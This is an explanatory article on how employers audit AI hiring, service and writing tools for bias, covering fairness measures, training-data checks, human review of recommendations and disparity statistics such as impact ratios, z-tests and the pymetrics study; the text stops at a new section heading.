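# Internal bias audits of workplace AI tools: what they can detect, and how far changing the prompt helps

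## What workplace AI tools decide and what a bias audit is

A bias audit is a structured check of whether a tool treats or affects groups of people differently. Employers run them on the artificial intelligence (AI) software that sorts their job applications, answers their customers, and drafts or grades their text. An audit is internal when the employer or vendor runs it on its own tool. Some employers run audits because a law requires it, and others because they want to find problems before a rejected applicant or a court does.

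In bias audits, a protected group is a set of people who share a trait on which the law forbids discrimination, such as race, sex, age or disability. A disparity is a measured difference in outcome between groups, whatever its cause. If a tool advances 40% of the men who apply and 30% of the women, the gap of ten percentage points is a disparity, whether the women had less experience or the tool marked them down for being women.

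A proxy is a detail that reveals or correlates with a protected trait without being one itself. The name of a women's college on a CV indicates the applicant's sex about as reliably as a first name does. Postcodes, career breaks and dialect are weaker clues to any one person's group, but a model that uses them across thousands of applications can still produce a disparity, even if its data has no column for race or sex.

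### Three kinds of tool

Hiring tools score, rank or reject applicants. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed four million applications that one vendor, pymetrics, screened for 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Applicants played 12 or 16 online games designed to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. A model turned the results into a score between 0 and 1, and pymetrics recommended applicants who scored above 0.5. The employer formally made the final choice, but each position drew 2,404 applications on average, and a recruiter was unlikely to look further at the 41.8% that pymetrics did not recommend.

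Service tools deal with customers or with the staff who serve them. Suppose a phone company has a chat assistant respond first to complaints. A customer writes that the last bill was wrong, and the assistant credits the account, asks for proof or passes the case to an employee. The assistant might ask people who write in a second language for proof more often than it asks others with the same complaint, and no single conversation would show this. Other service tools score recorded calls, and the call-centre worker bears the consequences.

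Content tools produce or judge text. A manager might paste rough notes on each member of a team into ChatGPT and ask for annual reviews. This use is hard to audit because there is no yes-or-no decision to count. The drafts may praise men for leading and women for helping, and any effect on pay comes months later, through whoever reads them. Tools that grade essays or training exercises are easier to check because they produce a number, but drafting is a more common use. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) found that writing and editing are the most common tasks for which workers in US firms use generative AI, well ahead of searching for information.

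In a survey by the Singapore National Employers Federation, 655 employers described nearly 3,000 uses of AI in human resources (HR), and a person had to confirm the result in 85% of them (Salim, 2026, *Nearly half of S’pore employers who use AI in HR do so*). The exceptions were mostly high-volume or routine tasks such as screening résumés and assessing skills, where an error can end an application before anyone has read it.

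In the two-week survey period that ended on May 3, 2026, 19.8% of US businesses reported having used AI in at least one business function during the previous two weeks, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Each business counts equally, so a florist who writes advertisements with a chatbot counts as much as a bank that screens 50,000 applicants. For November 2025 to January 2026, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* puts AI use at 18% of firms, or 32% when firms are weighted by their number of employees.

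One published figure for hiring alone is much higher. *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, an article from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), reports that 90% of US employers use AI screening tools. The underlying study takes this figure from *Hidden Workers*, by Fuller, Raman and colleagues, which surveyed executives in the United States, Britain and Germany in 2021. The survey counted recruiting software that filters or ranks candidates, including by plain rules such as "reject anyone without a degree", so the 90% is better read as a measure of automated filtering than of AI.

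### Models trained for one task and models that follow a prompt

The pymetrics models are task-trained, meaning that each does a single task, which it learned largely from one employer's own staff. For every role, the employer chose at least 50 people already working in it. Their game results served as examples of a good match, and random profiles from pymetrics's database served as examples of a poor one. The model was trained to tell the two sets apart, so it scores how closely a candidate resembles the current staff. The training data cannot show whether those staff are good at the job, or whether quite different people would be as good.

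A large language model (LLM) is trained on large amounts of text and produces text in reply to a prompt. It is a general-purpose tool. Students use LLMs for homework, and professionals use them to draft reports (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*). An employer can use one as a screening tool by writing a prompt that asks it to screen job applicants.

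The prompt is the text that the employer gives the model, which consists of standing instructions and the case to judge. A screening prompt might contain a job description, the sentence "Score this CV from 1 to 10 against the job description" and the CV. The employer might also add a fairness instruction, which is a sentence or passage telling the model to ignore group membership or not to discriminate. An example is "Do not take the applicant's race, sex, age or disability into account."

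Auditors can do different things with the two designs. If the vendor of a task-trained model cooperates, they can check the training records to see which employees the model was trained to compare applicants with. They can also rerun cases, because a model like pymetrics's always gives the same input the same score. Bommasani and colleagues had the vendor run a random sample of applicants through 495 models, nearly all for positions the applicants had never applied to, to see what the outcomes would have been. But auditors cannot test a pymetrics model by changing an applicant's name, because the model receives game results and no name.

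A prompted LLM presents different difficulties. The developer holds the training text, and there is far too much of it for an employer to inspect. But the input is ordinary language, so anyone can change one detail of a CV and submit it again. The answer may vary between runs for the same CV, so each query has to be repeated many times. Once the developer updates the model or someone in HR rewrites the prompt, the audit results apply to a tool the employer no longer uses.

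The available corrections differ too. The owner of a task-trained model can retrain it on other examples, drop an input that acts as a proxy or move the cut-off score. A model that takes in game results cannot be given a fairness instruction, because it does not accept written instructions. The user of an LLM usually cannot retrain it, but can strip identifying details from the CV first or rewrite the prompt. Rewriting the prompt takes minutes and costs almost nothing, so adding a fairness instruction is the obvious first thing to try, though it may not work.

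An employer may not know which design it has bought. Salim reports that in the Singapore survey, firms with more than 200 employees tended to use specialist HR products such as Workday, while smaller firms relied more on ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot. The specialist products are not necessarily task-trained models. Workday also sells AI agents for recruiting and performance management, and a specialist product can contain an LLM with a prompt that the vendor wrote and the customer never sees. Before planning an audit, the employer has to ask the vendor which models and prompts the product uses.

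### Three questions in "is it biased?"

People who ask whether a tool is biased may be asking about equal treatment, equal outcomes or equal accuracy. Equal treatment means that the tool gives the same result to two people who are identical except for their group. Equal outcomes means that the groups get similar results overall. Equal accuracy means that the tool is right equally often for each group and makes the same kinds of mistake. A tool can meet one of these standards and fail another.

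Imagine a warehouse that needs forklift drivers and receives 100 applications from group A and 100 from group B. Drivers must hold a licence, and 60 applicants in group A have one, compared with 30 in group B. For simplicity, assume that everyone with a licence can do the job and nobody without one can. The employer tries two tools. The strict tool advances everyone with a licence and nobody else. The adjusted tool adds points to group B's scores until 45 people from each group advance.

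| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Licence holders | 60 | 30 |
| Strict tool: advanced | 60 | 30 |
| Strict tool: wrong decisions | 0 | 0 |
| Adjusted tool: advanced | 45 | 45 |
| Adjusted tool: wrong decisions | 15 licence holders rejected | 15 people without a licence advanced |

The strict tool passes on equal treatment, since moving an applicant from one group to the other would not change the decision. It also passes on equal accuracy, since it makes no mistakes in either group. It fails on equal outcomes because group B advances at half the rate of group A, well below the four-fifths threshold that US regulators use as a rule of thumb.

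The adjusted tool produces equal outcomes by treating people differently. Some applicants without a licence go forward only because they belong to group B. The tool makes 85 correct decisions out of 100 in each group, but it rejects a quarter of the licence holders in group A and none of those in group B. A single accuracy figure per group can hide this difference, so an audit has to count wrongful rejections and wrongful acceptances separately.

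Better software would not solve this problem. Group A has 30 more licence holders than group B, so any tool that advances equal numbers from both must make at least 30 wrong decisions. The employer can, however, reconsider the requirement. If a new driver could earn the licence in the first week of work, the strict tool is rejecting 70 people in group B and 40 in group A for lacking something the warehouse could easily supply. Only the outcome figures give the employer a reason to check this, because the strict tool scores perfectly on the other two measures.

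The pymetrics data show a similar split between treatment and outcomes in real hiring. Treatment was equal only in the sense that the models took game results as input and no information about race, so two applicants who played identically got the same score from the same model. Bommasani and colleagues still found adverse impact against Black applicants, meaning a gap in selection both large and statistically significant, in 10.6% of the 772 positions with enough data to test. Pymetrics had set out to remove bias from each model before use, and outside researchers, in a study that pymetrics funded, had confirmed such constraints in the seven models they inspected. Bommasani and colleagues could not assess the models' accuracy because their data contain no independent measure of how good the applicants were. Under US law, the gap in outcomes can be enough to start an investigation, but it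 does not by itself make the employer's conduct illegal.

### The steps of an audit

The three questions require different data, some of it hard to get. An auditor can test an LLM for equal treatment in an afternoon, using invented CVs. Testing for equal outcomes requires real decisions and a record of each person's group. Race was missing for about 60% of pymetrics's applicants, partly because each employer chose whether to let the vendor collect it. Equal accuracy is the hardest to check because the auditor has to know who would have done the job well, and employers seldom learn that about people they turned down.

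An internal audit that takes all this into account runs roughly as follows:

1. Choose what to examine: the training data, the model's output or the final decision, and for which jobs and groups.
2. Measure disparities in the real decisions that the tool has already shaped.
3. Run controlled tests, chiefly paired tests, in which two inputs differ only in one signal of group membership, such as the name.
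4. Compare the test material with what the tool meets in daily use, and adapt the tests for service and writing tools, which may give no score or verdict.
5. Correct what turns up, by adding a fairness instruction, removing details from the input or changing the model itself.
6. Measure and test again, with fresh material, to find out whether the correction removed the disparity or only hid it from the first test.
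7. Give the results to someone who neither built nor bought the tool, and let that person check them.

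## Choosing what to examine: training data, model output or final decision

An auditor can look for bias in the data used to train a tool, in the scores and recommendations it produces, or in the employer's final decision on each applicant. Bias found at one of these points may not appear at the others. Employers have records of their own decisions and can usually obtain the tool's output, but many never see the training data.

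### Inspecting the training data

If the employer trained the model itself, or the vendor cooperates, the training data is an obvious place to start. The data also matters legally in the EU, where the AI Act gives providers of recruitment tools duties on data governance, as Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) note in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*.

The auditor first counts how many people from each group appear in the records for each job, because a company-wide total can look balanced even when nearly all the women work in one department. The count also has to separate the people whom the model learns to favour from everyone else. If 6% of the staff in a role are disabled, a sample of 50, the minimum at pymetrics, would contain about three disabled people, which is too few for a model to learn much about the group.

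The next thing to check is the label, the entry in each record that the model learns to predict, such as "hired" or "rated 4 out of 5 by the manager". The auditor finds out who made that judgement, by what rule, and whether they knew the person's group. The label often measures something other than merit. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) describes a case from Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. Its recruiters contact people in a CV database about open jobs, and software recommends 100 candidates for each job. Jobindex does not learn whom its client companies hire, so it trained the software on whether contacted candidates responded positively or negatively to the suggested job. That label measures a candidate's interest in the job, and it exists only for people a recruiter had already picked out. Kaya and Bogers suspect that the software learned old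 habits from a time when recruiters could still see names and photos.

The auditor then checks what the training data is missing. At Jobindex, 71% of the candidates whom recruiters contacted between April 2023 and July 2025 never replied, so most contacts yield no label. An employer that trains on performance ratings has a bigger gap, because it has no ratings for anyone it turned down. If past managers rejected most applicants over 55, the records cannot show how those applicants would have performed.

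Data on group membership may also be missing. In September 2021, Jobindex stopped asking new users for their gender so that recruiters would not take it into account. This also made it harder to check whether women and men fared equally. Kaya and Bogers had to infer gender from first names, using data from about 600,000 users who had stated theirs. They assigned each name the gender that most users with that name had reported. In tests, this method classified 94.5% of users and was almost always right about them (F1 score of 99.25 out of 100).

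The same exercise shows how strong a proxy a first name is, since a model that receives names can learn the link as easily as a researcher can. To find less obvious proxies, the auditor compares how often each detail occurs in each group, then trains a simple model to predict group membership from all the details together. The second step is necessary because several weak clues, such as a postcode, a school and a hobby, may together identify a group that none of them would identify alone.

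### The Amazon case

Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool is a well-known example of bias that came from training data. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report, drew on anonymous interviews with five people familiar with the project. Amazon began building the software in 2014 to give applicants one to five stars. The team trained 500 models for different jobs and locations on CVs the company had received over ten years, most of them from men. By 2015 the company had realised that the ratings for software developers and other technical posts were not gender-neutral. The models marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges.

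Counting the CVs would have revealed the imbalance, but an imbalance does not always lead to a penalty. Suppose a firm's records cover 900 men and 100 women, and the firm hired 10% of each. The word "women's" would not help a model predict who gets hired. If the firm hired 10% of the men and 5% of the women, the word predicts rejection, and a model trained to predict hiring may give lower scores to CVs that contain it. A model that scores resemblance to past recruits could penalise the word in either case, because few past recruits used it. An auditor therefore needs to know the labels and the training method as well as the number of CVs from men and women.

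Amazon edited the models to make them neutral to the terms it had found. According to Dastin's sources, this did not guarantee that the models would not find other ways of sorting candidates that could be discriminatory. One source said that the models also favoured verbs more common on male engineers' CVs, such as "executed" and "captured". The models recognised some 50,000 terms. Comparing men's and women's CVs would probably have turned up many that one sex used more, but it could not have shown which of them affected the ratings.

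The tool also often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, and Amazon had disbanded the team by the start of 2017. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations. The case is therefore good evidence of how a model can pick up bias from past records, but it does little to show that the tool harmed applicants.

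### Why balanced data can still produce a disparity

A hypothetical firm's training data looks fair because groups A and B are equally represented and no column records group membership. But 30% of the people in group A have a career gap, compared with 10% in group B. The firm then receives 1,000 applications from each group, with gaps in the same proportions, and its tool rejects everyone with a gap and advances everyone else.

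The tool advances 700 of 1,000 applicants from group A and 900 of 1,000 from group B, which gives selection rates of 70% and 90%. The impact ratio is 0.70 ÷ 0.90 = 0.78, just below the 0.8 threshold of the four-fifths rule. Neither counting the groups nor checking that the data omits group membership would have revealed the problem.

A search for proxies might find the career gap, but the auditor could easily dismiss the result because a gap predicts group membership only weakly. Guessing "group A" for every applicant with a gap and "group B" for everyone else would be right for 300 + 900 = 1,200 of the 2,000 applicants, or 60%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Even so, the career gap pushes the impact ratio below the threshold.

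The training data also doesn't show how the tool treats gaps. A tool that ignored them would advance everyone in this example, for a ratio of 1. If it rejected half of the people with gaps, it would advance 850 and 950, for a ratio of 0.89. The same training data could produce any of these tools. The concern is realistic, since TechTarget's *AI hiring bias* lists gaps between jobs among the details that screening software may associate with productivity. To learn how much a gap lowers an applicant's score, the auditor has to submit CVs with and without one and compare the results.

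Lopsided training data can also suggest a bias that the model doesn't have. If 95% of the forklift drivers in a warehouse's records are men, but the model has learned only to check for a licence, it will treat a woman with a licence the same as a man with one.

### Training data behind an LLM

Employers usually cannot inspect the text a general-purpose LLM was trained on. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, an annual assessment of how much AI developers disclose, lists training data among the topics on which companies are least transparent. In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) tested 29 models and found that only the Olmo 3 family had fully open training data.

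Even complete access to the original training text would leave a large gap in an audit, because developers train an LLM in stages. They first train it to predict the next word in a vast collection of text, which produces a base model. In post-training, they use examples of good answers, human preferences between answers, or rewards for correct results to turn the base model into an assistant that follows instructions. Post-training can also change the model's biases.

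Wang and colleagues measured that change by comparing ten base models with their post-trained versions. They gave the models profiles of invented candidates that explicitly stated each candidate's sex, race and disability status. Post-training made the models far more responsive to qualifications. It also multiplied a small existing advantage for women roughly fivefold, did much the same for Black candidates, and more than doubled the penalty for disabled candidates.

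Age shows a different pattern. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compared ten other pairs of base and post-trained models by having each model choose which of two applicants to interview. The post-trained models were 3.6% less likely than the base models to choose older applicants, and the shift appeared in eight of the ten pairs. Bone and colleagues used intermediate versions of Olmo to trace the age bias to the stage at which the developer trains the model on example answers. That stage also brought the largest improvement in choosing applicants by their qualifications, so a developer could not simply skip it.

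Because Olmo's post-training data is public, Wang and colleagues could also examine what the LLM was trained on, as an auditor does for a task-trained model. They had another LLM classify 110,295 examples from the safety part of the data. Disability appeared in 4.6% of them, gender in 5.8% and race in 5.1%. The gap was larger in text that argued for a group's equal standing, where disability appeared 34% less often than gender and 40% less often than race. Wang and colleagues suggest that this explains why post-training helped women and Black candidates but not disabled ones. The explanation is plausible, but confirming it would require retraining the model with more text about disability and checking whether the penalty shrank.

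There is also evidence that post-training leaves much of a model's bias in place. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) examined which occupations models associate with "he" and "she". For two model families, Mistral and Falcon, the biases of the base and post-trained versions had a correlation above 0.98. They concluded that post-training does not substantially change a model's biases. But the correlation only measures whether occupations keep their relative positions, so it would not change if every occupation moved equally far towards women.

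*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) examined stories that models wrote about workers whose gender the prompt did not specify. After the last stage of post-training, the odds that the model made the worker a woman were 3.14 times those of the base model. If the base model chose a woman 25% of the time for an occupation, the post-trained model would do so about 51% of the time. The base model's occupational stereotypes persisted despite this shift.

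LLMs used in hiring often favour women over equally qualified men, although much of their training text favours men. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) describes one hypothesis, that post-training overcorrects for the male-favouring text. The results of Wang and colleagues partly support this, because post-training increased the advantage for women. But their base models already slightly favoured women on average, so there was no preference for men to reverse. Such a reversal may occur in other models or tasks. More importantly for employers, nobody can infer the direction of an LLM's bias from its training text, so finding it requires testing the finished model.

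### From the tool's output to the final decision

Unless the tool rejects applicants automatically, its output is only a recommendation, and the person who reviews it can make a disparity smaller or larger. Suppose a tool recommends 50 of the 100 applicants in each of two groups, for an impact ratio of 1. A manager then drops 10 of those recommended from group A and 20 from group B. The employer interviews 40 people from group A and 30 from group B, so the ratio falls to 0.75, but an audit of the output alone would still find a ratio of 1.

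The reviewer may also reproduce the tool's bias. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) studied this with 528 people recruited online in the United States. Each participant screened CVs for four vacancies. Every vacancy had five candidates, all men: two white, two from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant), and one who was plainly unqualified. Earlier tests had shown the other four to be about equally qualified. Participants had four minutes to choose three candidates to interview. Anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate therefore had to pick two from one group and one from the other.

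In the first round participants saw no recommendations. In the other three, which came in random order, they saw recommendations the researchers had written to imitate a neutral, a moderately biased and a severely biased AI. The moderate bias matched the average preferences of three real models. The severe version recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. The bias favoured one group for some participants and the other group for the rest, so the researchers could separate the influence of the AI from people's own preferences. The table gives the results for well-paid jobs such as nurse practitioner and computer systems analyst.

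| Recommendations shown | Share of recommendations favouring white candidates | Probability that participants chose mostly white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

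Without AI recommendations, participants showed almost no racial preference. With a moderately biased AI, they reproduced its bias almost exactly, and they visibly resisted only when the bias was severe. The often-quoted figure of 90% comes from the severe condition, although some later work, including Kitahara and Yamaguchi's, attributes it to moderate bias. Even participants who rated the recommendations as poor shifted their choices towards them. When the AI was severely biased against white candidates for the well-paid jobs, these participants were 44.6% less likely to choose mostly white candidates than they had been without recommendations.

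Wilson and colleagues also had some participants take a test of unconscious associations before screening CVs. That group chose candidates who went against racial stereotypes up to 13% more often, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, so the effect needs further study before anyone relies on it as a safeguard. The main result is much firmer, though the design made it easy to follow the AI. The qualified candidates were equally good, so participants had no strong reason to reject a recommendation, unlike a recruiter who sees a better candidate lower on the list.

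Professionals often override AI recommendations. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) asked 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between applicants for a job or a loan in 12 pairs. Some decided alone. Others saw grades either from an AI that ignored gender and nationality or from one that favoured men and Germans. The researchers warned those who saw the second AI's grades that it might lead them to discriminate. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more money by following the AI.

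Participants' willingness to override recommendations did not protect applicants from the biased AI. Participants who decided alone slightly favoured women, those with the fair AI showed no gender preference, and those with the biased AI favoured men. Participants followed the two AIs equally often, and they overrode recommendations partly to suit their own preferences, such as Italians' preference for Italian applicants. A high rate of overrides is therefore not evidence that reviewers are correcting bias.

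At Jobindex, recruiters reduced a gender disparity. Kaya and Bogers calculated the share of women in the CV database who reached each stage and divided it by the share of men. For the 37,070 jobs in which recruiters looked at the software's recommendations, contacting the top candidates automatically would have given a ratio of 0.71. Among the recommended candidates whom recruiters contacted, the ratio was 0.79. Recruiters then searched the database themselves, and the ratio for everyone they contacted was 0.85. They did not see candidates' names, photos or gender.

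For jobs in which recruiters skipped the recommendations, the ratio was 0.81. Kaya and Bogers take the difference between 0.81 and 0.85 as a sign that people and software work best together, but recruiters chose when to skip the recommendations and may have done so for different kinds of job. The rise from 0.71 to 0.79 is better evidence of correction because it concerns the same jobs. These recruiters also had far more opportunity to disagree with the recommendations than the participants in the experiment by Wilson and colleagues, since they viewed about 106 CVs per job and could consider candidates outside the list.

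These results vary too much to give a general figure for how much human review corrects a tool's output, so each employer has to measure its own. For each applicant, it should record the tool's output, whether anyone opened the application, and the final decision. The auditor can then calculate the impact ratio before and after human review. If nobody opens the applications that the tool ranks low, the ranking is in effect the final decision for those applicants.

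An employer with enough final decisions to analyse should start with those, because they determine who gets an interview. If the decisions show a disparity, the tool's output helps to locate its source, and the training data may help to explain it.

| Object of the audit | What the auditor needs | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The records, their labels and the history of how people produced them; group membership, stated or inferred | Scarce groups, labels based on biased judgements, missing records, possible proxies | How much weight the tool gives each detail; for an LLM, the effects of later training |
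| Model output | Scores or recommendations for real applicants, or permission to submit test cases | Disparities in what the tool recommends; with test cases, the effect of a name or a career gap | What reviewers do with the recommendations; often, why the model scores as it does |
| Final decision | Outcomes and group membership for many applicants, ideally with the tool's output for each | Disparities that applicants actually experience, including those that reviewers add or remove | Whether the tool, the reviewer or the applicant pool caused the disparity, unless the employer recorded each stage |

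## Calculating disparities from real decisions

An employer that has kept records of its hiring decisions can check them for disparities in a spreadsheet. The spreadsheet needs one row per application, with columns for the job, the date, the tool's output, the final decision and the applicant's group. The applicant's group is usually the hardest column to fill.

Most employers get that information by asking applicants. Answering should be voluntary, and the employer should keep the answers from both the tool and the people making the decisions. The employer must also ask everyone who applies. If it asks only the people it interviews, it can't calculate what share of each group it advanced, because it has no data on the applicants it turned down.

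The auditor also has to decide who counts as an applicant. Some people abandon the online form halfway or withdraw after the first email. Counting or excluding them is defensible, but the auditor should choose before seeing the results to avoid being tempted by whichever rule makes the disparity smaller. Neither rule covers people who never applied. If an advertisement puts off most older workers, selection rates among those who do apply may still be equal across age groups.

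### Selection rates, impact ratios and the z-test

A group's selection rate is the number of its members who advance divided by the number who applied. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Under the four-fifths rule in the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's guidelines on selection procedures (EEOC, 1978), federal agencies generally treat an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact.

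The ratio measures the size of a gap but not whether chance could explain it. Even a tool that ignored group membership would rarely advance exactly the same share of each group. To check for chance, the auditor can use a two-sample z-test. Let a be the selection rate of the most selected group and m its number of applicants, and let b and n be the same figures for the other group. The auditor first calculates the pooled rate p, the share of all these applicants who advanced, and then z:

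p = (a × m + b × n) ÷ (m + n)

z = (a − b) ÷ √(p × (1 − p) × (1/m + 1/n))

The square root is the typical size of a gap that arises by chance, so z is the observed gap as a multiple of that size.

Suppose an insurer uses a tool to screen applicants for a job as a claims handler. The tool advances 120 of 200 applicants from group X and 90 of 200 from group Y. The selection rates are 60% and 45%, so the impact ratio for group Y is 0.45 ÷ 0.60 = 0.75. The pooled rate is 210 ÷ 400 = 0.525, which gives a standard error of about 0.05 for the difference between the two rates. That difference is 0.15, so z is 0.15 ÷ 0.05, or about 3.0.

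By convention, a gap is statistically significant if z is at least 1.96. If group membership made no difference, chance would produce a gap that large in either direction about one time in 20, and a z of 3.0 or more about one time in 370. The claims job fails both tests, so it shows adverse impact.

Auditors need both tests because each can mislead on its own. Suppose a tool advances 10,000 of 20,000 applicants from one group and 9,800 of 20,000 from another. The difference is statistically significant (z = 2.0), but the ratio is 0.98, and few people would call the gap important. With small samples, the ratio is unreliable. If a tool gave every applicant a 50% chance of advancing, and 20 people applied from each of two groups, the ratio of the lower rate to the higher would fall below 0.8 in about 46% of such samples. With 200 applicants from each group, that would happen about 3% of the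 time.

Even when the ratio is above 0.8, the EEOC guidelines allow agencies to find adverse impact if the gap is both statistically and practically significant. The ratio can also be high despite a large difference in rejection rates when a tool rejects few people. A filter that advances 95% of group X and 85% of group Y has a ratio of 0.89, although it rejects members of group Y three times as often.

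Gaps also build up over several stages. Say a tool advances 50% of group X and 45% of group Y, for a ratio of 0.90. A manager then interviews 60% of the people it advanced from group X and 51% of those from group Y, for a ratio of 0.85. Overall, 30% of group X and about 23% of group Y reach an interview, for a ratio of 0.77. Each stage passes the four-fifths rule, but the whole process fails it. The guidelines tell employers to check the whole process first, and to examine its parts if it shows adverse impact.

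### How merging jobs can hide a disparity

The insurer also uses the tool to hire sales agents. For this job, it advances 100 of 200 applicants from group X and 120 of 200 from group Y. Someone preparing a summary for the board might add together the figures for the two jobs.

| | Group X advanced | Group Y advanced | Impact ratio of the less selected group | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1, claims handler | 120 of 200 (60%) | 90 of 200 (45%) | 0.75 | 3.0 |
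| Job 2, sales agent | 100 of 200 (50%) | 120 of 200 (60%) | 0.83 | 2.0 |
| Both jobs merged | 220 of 400 (55%) | 210 of 400 (52.5%) | 0.95 | 0.7 |

The merged figures pass easily, and would do so even if the claims job paid twice as much as the sales job. The tool's bias toward group Y in sales does not help someone from group Y who wanted to handle claims.

Merging can also create a disparity that exists in neither job. For example, a tool might advance 80% of applicants for an easy job and 20% for a hard one, with no difference between groups. If 300 people from group X apply for the easy job and 100 for the hard one, and the numbers are reversed for group Y, the tool advances 260 of the 400 applicants from group X and 140 of the 400 from group Y. The merged ratio is 0.54, entirely because the groups applied for the two jobs in different proportions.

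An auditor should therefore calculate the figures separately for each job, as in the guidelines. The official guidance for New York City's audit law, however, appears to combine figures across jobs and even across employers.

### When there are too few applicants

Many employers will never have 200 applicants per group for one job. Suppose a small firm uses the same tool to hire a claims handler and gets 20 applicants from each group. It advances 12 from group X and 9 from group Y, the same rates as before. The impact ratio is still 0.75, but z falls to about 0.95, well below 1.96. If the firm had advanced one more person from group Y, the ratio would have been 0.83.

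The tool is just as biased as it was at the insurer, but the firm is unlikely to find out. If the true rates are 60% and 45%, a sample of this size has only about a one-in-seven chance of producing a significant result in that direction. The firm would need roughly 170 applicants from each group to raise that chance to four in five. When a small employer reports "no statistically significant disparity", its sample may simply be too small to detect one.

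To remedy this, the guidelines suggest using evidence from a longer period or from similar uses of the same procedure elsewhere. At 20 applicants per group each year, with the same rates, z would reach 1.90 after four years and 2.12 after five, but few AI tools stay unchanged for that long. Evidence from elsewhere is quicker to get if the vendor will share it, but the other employers must be using the same model in the same way for a similar job. Otherwise, the firm would again be combining data that aren't comparable.

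A firm with several jobs that each have few applicants can also use a stratified test, such as the Mantel–Haenszel test, which compares the groups within each job and then adds up the differences. If five jobs each had 20 applicants per group, and the firm advanced 12 from group A and 9 from group B in each job, the test would give a z of about 2.1. It avoids the false alarms that can arise when groups apply for different jobs, but gaps in opposite directions still cancel out.

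### Four million applications at pymetrics

The study of pymetrics by Bommasani and colleagues, which covers four million applications to 1,746 positions, shows what analyzing jobs separately can reveal in real data.

Across all positions combined, the models recommended 58.3% of applications from white people, 56.8% from Hispanic people, 53.3% from Asian people and 52.5% from Black people. Dividing the Black rate by the white rate gives an impact ratio of 0.90. The paper also gives an aggregate ratio of 0.84 for Black applicants, apparently because it compares their rate in each position with that of the position's most selected group before averaging. Both ratios are above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8.

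An earlier analysis by pymetrics's own researchers also found no difference between groups that would call for scrutiny, but it reported only merged figures. The outside study that pymetrics funded looked at individual models, but only seven, compared with 555 in the later data. It also checked how pymetrics built those models, which does not show what happens when people apply for the jobs. Bommasani and colleagues had more freedom than a paid auditor, because their agreement let pymetrics remove confidential information from the paper but not block its findings.

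The team tested each position that had at least 30 applicants who had stated their race. Even if the models treated everyone alike, 772 tests with a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about 39 significant results. The team therefore applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which aims to keep false alarms to 5% of the results it flags.

The correction works on p-values. A p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one. The auditor ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a limit, which is 0.05 times its rank divided by the number of tests. The auditor then finds the largest p-value that is within its limit, and counts it and all the smaller ones as significant. Suppose the insurer tests ten jobs. The claims job has the smallest p-value, 0.003, and its limit is 0.05 × 1 ÷ 10 = 0.005, so it stays significant.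 The sales job comes second with 0.044, which is above its limit of 0.010. If none of the other eight p-values is within its limit, the sales job no longer counts as significant.

| Group | Positions tested | Adverse impact before correction | Adverse impact after correction | Share of the group's applications that went to the positions remaining after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
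| Asian | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

The correction removes most of the Hispanic results but leaves well over half of the Black and Asian ones. But a regulator investigating one employer over one job is not running 772 tests, and Bommasani and colleagues note that the uncorrected results may matter just as much for enforcement.

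The last column is larger than the share of positions because the affected positions drew many applications. They received 39,986 applications from Black people and 115,317 from Asian people. The 26% figure for Black people and the 15% figure for Asian people are shares of applications, although the article by Stanford HAI describes them as shares of applicants. 30.7% of Black applicants and 18.5% of Asian applicants applied to at least one affected position. If the models had recommended both groups at the rate of the most selected group in each of these positions, about 11,500 more applications from Black people and 29,300 more from Asian people would have gone forward.

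Merging positions hid most of the adverse impact even within broad occupations. In computing and mathematical jobs, the overall ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, just above the 0.8 threshold, but 8 of the 48 positions tested showed adverse impact after correction. Sales jobs had a ratio of 0.94, and 2 of 64 positions showed adverse impact. Architecture and engineering was the only occupational group with a merged ratio below 0.8 for Black or Asian applicants, and it had at most ten positions to test for either group.

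These results from one vendor's game-based models are strong evidence that merged figures can hide disparities, but little evidence of how often an LLM that reads CVs would produce one. The company usually used a cut-off score of 0.5 in its publications, but some employers sorted applicants into three or five bands instead, and nobody outside those firms knows whom they finally hired.

### Applicants whom every employer rejects

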